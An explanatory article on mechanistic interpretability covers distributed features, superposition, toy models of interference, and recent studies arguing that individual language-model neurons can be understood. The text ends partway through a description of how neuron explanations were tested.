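# Distributed features in neural networks, and whether a model can take apart its own internal units

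## What is a feature, and when is it distributed?

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, and training sets the weights that each layer applies. A distributed feature is a property, such as "this text is in French", that a network represents by a pattern of values over many of its internal units instead of by the value of one unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to papers that Geoffrey Hinton and others published in 1986. Distributed features complicate mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. If every unit represented one feature, a researcher could explain a network by going through its units one at a time. When features are distributed, the researcher first has to work out which patterns represent them.

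### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It begins by swapping each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. From then on the layers change that vector only by adding to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Writing h for the stream, and leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions:

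h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. This view goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads. For the current position, each head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream.

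The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Its formula is W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each row of the matrix W₁ produces one weighted sum of the stream's entries. A non-linear function σ then acts on each sum separately, and W₂ converts the results back into a vector of the stream's length. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer models multiply the result by a second weighted sum, so the product can be negative.

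A neuron is one of these intermediate numbers, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector (its column of W₂) to the stream. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers.

### Features as directions

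"Feature" has no settled definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists at least three uses: a direction in activation space, an entry in a dictionary that a second network has learned, and a node in a circuit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered three working definitions and warned against committing to one too early. Barez and colleagues use a practical definition, in which a feature is a structure in activation space that predicts when a concept is present and has a causal effect on what the model does with it. Most researchers take that structure to be a direction.

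Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose values may be negative, and represents two features, "French" and "about law". In one network, French has the direction (1, 0), along the first neuron, and law has the direction (0, 1), along the second. French at strength 5 produces the activations (5, 0). In another network, French has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and law has (0.8, −0.6). These directions are still perpendicular, but neither lines up with a neuron. French at strength 5 now produces (3, 4), law at strength 5 produces (4, −3), and a text with both at that strength produces their sum, (7, 1).

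Neither the 7 nor the 1 means much alone. But anyone who knows the two directions can recover both features by multiplying entry by entry and adding: 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 for French, and 7 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 5 for law, so the second network holds the same information as the first.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the traditional names in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The first network uses a local code, in which a single neuron encodes a concept, and the second uses a distributed code, in which a pattern across several neurons does. Klindt and colleagues also tested whether activations add up in a real vision network. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant, plus its activations for a picture of a pink ball, came close to its activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was better than a baseline for the network's activations but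 not for the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, but the contrast with pixels suggests that the additivity comes from the network rather than the pictures.

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so a network can use any amount of non-linear computation to recognise French. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a weak form, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. The weak form is well supported, but there are counterexamples to the strong form. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B both arrange the days of the week around a circle.

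The answer can also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small transformer trained to continue games of Othello. Researchers looked for a direction in its activations that separated black stones from white ones, but the best one they found was correct only 62 to 75% of the time. When they looked for a direction that separated "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The model did represent the board along directions, but relative to the player whose turn it was.

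### Polysemantic neurons and what might cause them

The first neuron of the angled network takes the value 3 on a French text and 4 on a legal one. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues also require that changing its activation affect the model's behaviour on each of them. The best-known case is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that, according to Anthropic (2023), responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

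Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. The angled network has only two features, in perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, yet both its neurons are polysemantic. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons.

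The simplest other possible explanation for a polysemantic neuron is that, as in the example, the features are perpendicular but happen not to line up with the neurons. Training puts little pressure on them to line up if the two features rarely occur together, because mixing them then causes few errors. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Sometimes the computation itself depends on a mixture. For example, a network can multiply x by y through the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and its neurons will then respond to x + y, which is large when either number is.

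Non-linear features may also explain why some neurons respond to several things. If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, a neuron that picks up one axis of that circle fires on several neighbouring days and isn't specific to any of them. This seems to explain neurons that respond to related things better than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Composition could produce the stranger mixtures. Three neurons could label eight words with the binary numbers 000 to 111. Each neuron would then be on for four words that may have nothing in common. The words also wouldn't each have their own direction in the additive sense, because the codes 001 and 010 add up to 011, which is the code of a third word. No one has shown a language model storing ordinary concepts like this, but a network that had to memorise arbitrary data might use such a code.

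Cammarata proposes a more mundane explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

How to separate the features depends on which explanation is right. If the features are perpendicular to each other but rotated relative to the axes, one change of coordinates gives each feature its own axis. Under superposition there are more features than axes, so no such change of coordinates exists, and separating the features takes more complex methods.

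### Where the axes mean something

Whether the difference between the two example networks matters depends on what happens to the numbers next. If they go straight into another matrix, one could rotate the axes by any angle, build the opposite rotation into that matrix, and get a network that computes the same function. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that there is no more reason to study one set of axes than any other.

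A ReLU changes this. In the first network, law at strength 5 is (0, 5), which ReLU leaves unchanged. In the angled network it is (4, −3), which ReLU turns into (4, 0). Measured along the two directions, the result is 3.2 for law and 2.4 for French, although the text contained no French. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it mixes tilted features but not features that lie along neurons. This gives some reason to expect training to align features with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee alignment. It also makes it sensible to ask what a given neuron stands for.

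The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, which can compensate for any rotation of its axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after adjusting its rescaling step so that it did not depend on the axes. The test multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that read from the stream and the reverse rotation into every matrix that wrote to it. The model's prediction error changed only slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starts.

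With nothing to favour one coordinate over another, a feature in a residual stream of d entries should spread over all of them, with each carrying about 1/√d of the feature's size. For that model, which has 1,280 entries, this is roughly 3%. Almost every feature in the residual stream is therefore distributed, so calling one "distributed" adds very little information. The term is more informative in an MLP layer, where a single neuron could have represented the feature.

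In practice, however, some coordinates of the stream have values far larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 of them in a typical layer. They ruled out the rescaling step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and came to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with ordinary gradient descent. A measure of how extreme the largest coordinates are, which is zero for a bell curve, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. This was one very small model, but the comparison is clean. It shows that the training method can give the stream special axes even though the architecture does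 not.

### Reading, ablation and injection

Given a candidate unit, whether a neuron or a direction, researchers can test it by reading it, removing it or adding it.

Reading means measuring how strongly the unit is active and checking whether that predicts the concept. The sums that recovered French and law from (7, 1) were readings, and so was the Othello result. A good reading shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

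Ablation means removing a unit and checking what changes. Removing the French direction from (7, 1) leaves (4, −3), which is law at its original strength of 5. Setting the first neuron to zero instead leaves (0, 1), which changes both features, to 0.8 for French and −0.6 for law. In this example, ablation favours the direction over the neuron as the unit. When an ablation changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

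Injection, also called steering, adds the unit's direction to the activations while the model runs. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers turned towards the bridge. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a 2026 website, tested every neuron in Qwen3-8B by asking the model "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's output vector added to the stream and once with it subtracted. The model called itself something other than an AI in about 4% of the 884,736 replies, according to an AI judge's labels. When the vector of one neuron in layer 7 was added, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." The injected vectors were very large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole stream vector. They show what a direction can do to a model, which may be quite different from what the neuron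 does at its normal strength.

It is still an open question what the units of a network are, because even a unit that passes every test may not be the only candidate. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Its success does not rule out other structures elsewhere in the model that also represent refusal. Neurons also remain candidates, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned dictionaries that were meant to replace them.

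These three tests don't show whether the model can take those units apart itself, because a researcher picks the direction and does the arithmetic from outside. A transformer does take the dot product of its activations with each row of W₁, which is a direction, but the result only feeds the next step of the computation. Native decomposition would require an operation within the model that picks out an internal unit with parts and makes those parts separately available.

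## How can a network store more features than it has neurons?

A layer with m neurons has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so under superposition some features must overlap. A readout of one feature then also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it, which researchers call interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts overlapping features as superposition only if a single decoder (any rule that turns activations back into feature values) recovers all of them to within a stated error.

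### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has one number, h, and two features, French and law, each either absent (0) or present (1). The network stores French as +1 and law as −1, so h = French − law. A decoder can recover French as ReLU(h) and law as ReLU(−h). This gives the right answer for a text with one of the features or neither. If a text has both, they cancel to h = 0 and the decoder misses both.

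Suppose French and law are each present in 5% of texts, independently of each other. Both are present in 0.25% of texts, and the decoder makes two errors on each of those, or an average of 0.005 errors per text. Giving the whole dimension to French and always guessing that law is absent would produce 0.05 errors per text, ten times as many. Shi and colleagues show that with this decoder, sharing the dimension produces fewer errors whenever each feature is present less than half the time.

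The ReLU is essential because a purely linear readout of French falls every time law appears. Even the best linear readout explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains about 95% when each feature appears 5% of the time, and more as the features become rarer. A network may therefore still represent a feature that a linear probe reads badly.

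### Nearly perpendicular directions

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the overlap between two features can be much smaller. Two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m in size, or 0.03 when m is 1,000. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

The main constraint is how many features are active at once. When k unrelated features are active at strength 1 in a space of m dimensions, their effects on the readout of another feature partly cancel, leaving a total of typically about √(k/m). With 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 0.14, which a network could probably tolerate. With 1,000 active features, it is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore needs sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs.

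*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many neurons a layer needs if any k of its N features may be active together. With a sufficiently powerful non-linear decoder, about k log(N/k) neurons are enough. If each feature has to be readable by one fixed weighted sum, the number needed grows almost as fast as k². The easier half of the proof shows that if every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can't interfere by more than ε in total. The harder half shows that no arrangement avoids the near-k² growth, even if the network writes a feature along one direction and reads it along another.

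Both results allow exponentially many features. The linear result is probably closer to what a transformer can use in a single step, because a neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum, and Garg and colleagues found that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't help much. But both results are guarantees for every possible combination of k features, and a network only has to handle the combinations that occur. Neither result establishes whether training would find such an arrangement.

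### The toy model

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find one, using a model with only two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x lists the values of n features. The matrix W compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and its transpose Wᵀ expands these into n readouts, one per feature. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, so feature j adds (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ to the readout of feature i. When i ≠ j, this term is interference. The bias b shifts each readout before the ReLU.

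Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight given to errors on feature i.

In one experiment, the model had five dimensions for 20 features, each less important than the last. Without the ReLU, it kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were usually present. As they became rarer, it began to store extra features in opposite pairs, like French and law above. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest.

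This follows from the formula. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes the other readouts below zero, and the ReLU removes the error without weakening the true signal. A negative bias also removes errors from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signal. Storing another feature therefore helps only if the benefit outweighs the errors that occur when several features are active. The best arrangement changes suddenly as sparsity rises, because a different solution begins to give a lower loss.

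With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the model sorted its features into small geometric shapes, many of them in subspaces perpendicular to each other. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2. Features in a triangle score 2/3, in a tetrahedron 3/4, in a pentagon 2/5, and in a square antiprism (eight features in three dimensions) 3/8. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regularity of these shapes was partly an artifact of the model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that even when features are equal, narrow toy models represent some of them and drop the rest, while wide ones represent them all.

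### The pentagon, step by step

Five directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, are 72° apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and non-neighbours have cos 144° = −0.81. A bias of −0.31 exactly cancels the interference from one active neighbour. With active features at strength 1, the readouts are:

| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
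| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, readout 1 is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its neighbours are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Only the correct feature remains active, but its value is too low. Trained models compensate by making the vectors longer.

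In the second row, each active feature gets 0.31 from its neighbour, which cancels the bias: 1 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 1.

In the third row, each active feature gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both are missing from the output. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.31 from each. After the bias, its output is 0.31, although it was never in the input.

The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The two features together therefore produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, and even a better decoder couldn't tell the two cases apart.

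How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, no feature is active on 77% of inputs and exactly one is active on 20%. Only about 1% of inputs have exactly two active features that are non-neighbours.

### When features occur together

Most of these experiments used independent features, but the features of real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. In this model, interference was often useful. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", which was usually a good guess.

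The result looked different from polygons. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. With 200, words of similar meaning formed clusters. These faded at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Language models contain similar circles and clusters, and developers commonly train them with weight decay. This makes the experiment a better guide to the geometry of real models than the pentagon, but it still uses a toy model, and the researchers decided in advance that the features were words.

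### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store and read back existing ones, and computing them is harder. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of yes-or-no tasks. A layer can store the answers to exponentially many such tasks, but a network of fixed depth with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m of them.

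Some computation in superposition is possible, though. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 inputs. When the inputs were rarely active, the network shared neurons between them and handled more features than it had neurons. Many of those neurons had a large weight for one input and small weights for others. Neurons in language models often show a similar pattern, in which the strongest activations share a clear theme and the weaker ones are mixed.

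In one method, the network made the interference between two features unequal. A neuron took in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and passed its value to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. Each feature reached its own output at the right size, but B disturbed output A by a quarter of B's strength, while A disturbed output B by four times A's strength. Whenever A would have caused this larger error, a second neuron pushed output B far below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

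Each of those neurons served only a few features. A feature spread over very many neurons might seem unable to use the non-linearity, because each neuron would receive too little of it. For example, many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. If a feature lies along a single neuron, GELU turns inputs of +1 and −1 into outputs of 0.84 and −0.16, so it treats them very differently. If the feature is instead spread evenly over 100 neurons, a direction of length 1 has entries of 1/√100 = 0.1, so each neuron receives only +0.1 or −0.1, where GELU is nearly a straight line. Measured along the same direction, the outputs are then 0.54 and −0.46, so almost none of the non-linearity remains.

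The solution is to make the input larger, but only by a factor of √n for n neurons. With 100 neurons, making the input 10 times larger gives each neuron an input of ±1 again. The outputs become 8.4 and −1.6, the same shape as before at ten times the size.

This has two limitations. Larger inputs interfere more, so fewer features can be active at once. The direction also needs mostly positive or mostly negative entries. If half are +0.1 and half −0.1, the curves cancel and the combined response is exactly a straight line, at any scale. Many of the nearly perpendicular directions in a wide layer have roughly balanced signs, so far fewer directions are available for this kind of computation than for storage.

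The arithmetic shows that widely distributed computation is possible, but not that trained MLP layers do it. Some researchers now argue that superposition was the wrong explanation for well-known messy neurons.

### Interference in a trained language model

Superposition is harder to show in a real model because nobody has a list of the model's true features. One way around this is to start with tokens, which are known. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It had a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream had only 256 entries.

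Part of each prediction comes straight from the current token, whose vector passes through the residual stream to the output matrix. Multiplying the embedding and output matrices gives a "virtual weight" for each pair of current and next token. There are nearly 17 million pairs, but the two matrices contain only about 2 million numbers, so training can't set every virtual weight separately, and some will be side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

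Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had already found interference weights in a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained the model twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

In the language model, for example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. That weight could only make predictions worse, but it had little effect because other parts of the model usually outweighed it.

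To study the whole model, Turner and colleagues replaced its MLP with a learned dictionary of 4,096 features and kept a correction for what the dictionary missed. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's "effectiveness", the size of its effect on the output. For a sample of weights, they also estimated "helpfulness", the average rise in prediction error when they removed the weight. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights lowered the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average, and removing 85% lowered it by about 7%.

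The underlying network still isn't simple. Of 7,765 sampled weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million helpful weights in a very small model. Most of them matter little, since an estimated 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a simpler description.

The "IN" example is good evidence that superposition has side effects in a trained transformer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. But it comes from a one-layer model and concerns the residual stream, so it doesn't show that MLP neurons share features in the same way.

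### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure the amount of superposition directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all the latent activation over many inputs, the number of "effective features" is

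F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share neurons.

The method worked well on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, where its results had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the models' own weights. In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, the measure never rose above one effective feature per neuron. This was consistent with another result: the transformers failed at the task when Bereska and colleagues compressed them further. The probable reason is that such tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse.

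For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the numbers are less clear. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for one early MLP layer, out of 21,000 latents that were ever active, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. The factor of 20 seems to come from dividing 10,000 by 512, the length of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer has 2,048 neurons in the usual sense, so the ratio would be roughly 3 using the count in the text, or 5 using the one in the caption.

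Even the lower ratio is weak evidence of superposition, because the count depends on the dictionary. In a test on a small network, the number of effective features kept growing with the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as an absolute count.

One such comparison contradicted a prediction from the toy model. As superposition formed in that model, it became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. This suggested that training a network to resist adversarial examples should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that in image classifiers, the effect of this training depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% on some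 two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on some ten-class tasks.

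## Can single neurons be understood after all?

Early researchers studied neural networks one neuron at a time, and in image models they found many neurons that matched recognisable things. This approach seemed to fail with language models. In Anthropic's 2023 study *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons from a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to training second networks that break activations into other parts.

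Shone and Dunlap give three reasons why researchers moved away from studying single neurons. Neurons fired on many unrelated inputs. Representations seemed to change between layers, which would make a neuron in layer 10 hard to relate to one in layer 20. And some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to involve many neurons at once. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons with newer models and better tools and challenged all three reasons.

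### What a gated neuron does

Most recent language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream. Two of them, g and u, read from the stream x, and the third, w, determines what the neuron adds back:

a = σ(g · x) × (u · x)

addition to the stream = a × w

Here a is the neuron's activation. The function σ is usually SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The sum g · x therefore acts as a gate. When it is well below zero, the activation is small whatever the value of u · x. When it is well above zero, u · x decides whether the activation is positive or negative:

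| g · x | u · x | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative activations. Quite different texts can activate the two poles, and their effects are opposite, because a positive activation adds a multiple of w to the stream and a negative one subtracts a multiple of w. A researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest activations will miss the texts that activate the negative pole.

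### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with about 459,000 neurons. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, so after "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs, and tried to find the neurons responsible for it.

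To test a candidate circuit, they left its neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activations:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the full model − gap with no neurons)

"No neurons" here means every neuron is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the test in reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others alone. This score should be 0 if the circuit contains everything relevant.

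Earlier studies had found that circuits built from neurons had to be much larger than circuits built from the entries of a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues trace this partly to the fact that those studies measured the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix has converted the activations into a vector for the residual stream. The coordinates of that vector have no special meaning, so a simple computation can look spread across many of them. Measuring the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

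The other choice was how to rank the neurons. Ablating each one would be slow, so researchers estimate its importance from gradients, which give the effect of a tiny change. A common method averages the gradient over many steps between two inputs, which takes a lot of compute and is often noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each non-linear step as multiplication by the number that applied on that input, held fixed, and splits the credit evenly when the network multiplies two quantities together. A neuron's score is the resulting gradient times the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural. With this ranking, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, which made them as sparse a description as the dictionary entries.

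The task is narrow, though. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural sentences, because the average values of the other neurons can supply much of what the sentences have in common. The result is also about how few neurons the behaviour depends on, not whether a person can understand them.

A second experiment used 50 questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer,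 and the change matched the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

This is strong evidence that some individual neurons have a clear role in reasoning, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because Arora and colleagues picked the 23 neurons by hand for their clear descriptions. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

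### Was the early evidence misleading?

Cammarata makes the much broader claim that most neurons were understandable all along and that researchers misread the cases that suggested otherwise. The argument starts with InceptionV1, the image model with the neuron for cats and cars. Researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but added later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. By Cammarata's count, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

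Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version would have separate neurons for specific cars. If networks put unrelated features into the same neurons when they run short of room, the smallest versions should have had the strangest mixtures instead.

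The toy models of superposition could hardly have shown this, because their features were usually independent and equally unrelated to one another. A network without room for all of them had no sensible broader category to merge them into, so it could only drop features or make them overlap. Images of different cars have a lot in common, so merging them loses much less information. The two results are therefore compatible, and how much superposition a real network needs may depend on how much structure its data has.

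A famous example also looks weaker on re-examination. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

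Cammarata thinks most of what remains is the kind of growth that took one neuron from "iy" to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this "recursive generalization", because a neuron's offshoots grow offshoots of their own. If this is right, anyone who follows a confusing neuron through training should see a chain of small extensions, whereas under superposition, new meanings could be unrelated to the old ones. Cammarata says such chains appear everywhere examined so far, including in the neurons of the original InceptionV1 design that are hardest to understand.

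In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations a researcher looks. For example, one neuron fires most strongly on the *Titanic* and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. An automatic tool also listed some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only used the preceding text.

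The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner models have become, because the 2023 and 2026 studies used different models, tools and criteria. Counting poles instead of neurons also affects the result. If a neuron activated positively for French and negatively for law, both poles would count as clean, even though the neuron represented two unrelated features. A high share of clean poles therefore limits how many unrelated features can be packed into each neuron, but still allows up to two.

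*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from another image model, AlexNet (2012). Explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. AlexNet's old architecture may have produced messy neurons, as Cammarata argues InceptionV1's did, but nobody seems to have retrained AlexNet to check.

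### Testing descriptions of neurons

Judging by eye whether a neuron makes sense leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such judgments with predictions that could prove wrong. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is a follow-up from the same company, Goodfire, rather than an independent check.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert handles every token. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. The result matters because neurons look most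 confusing when they activate weakly, and the model can do without most of these weak activations.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later ones used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". This sorts a neuron's activations by their role in the computation, so activations on two texts with different subjects can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

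AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which had to pass three tests:

- In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
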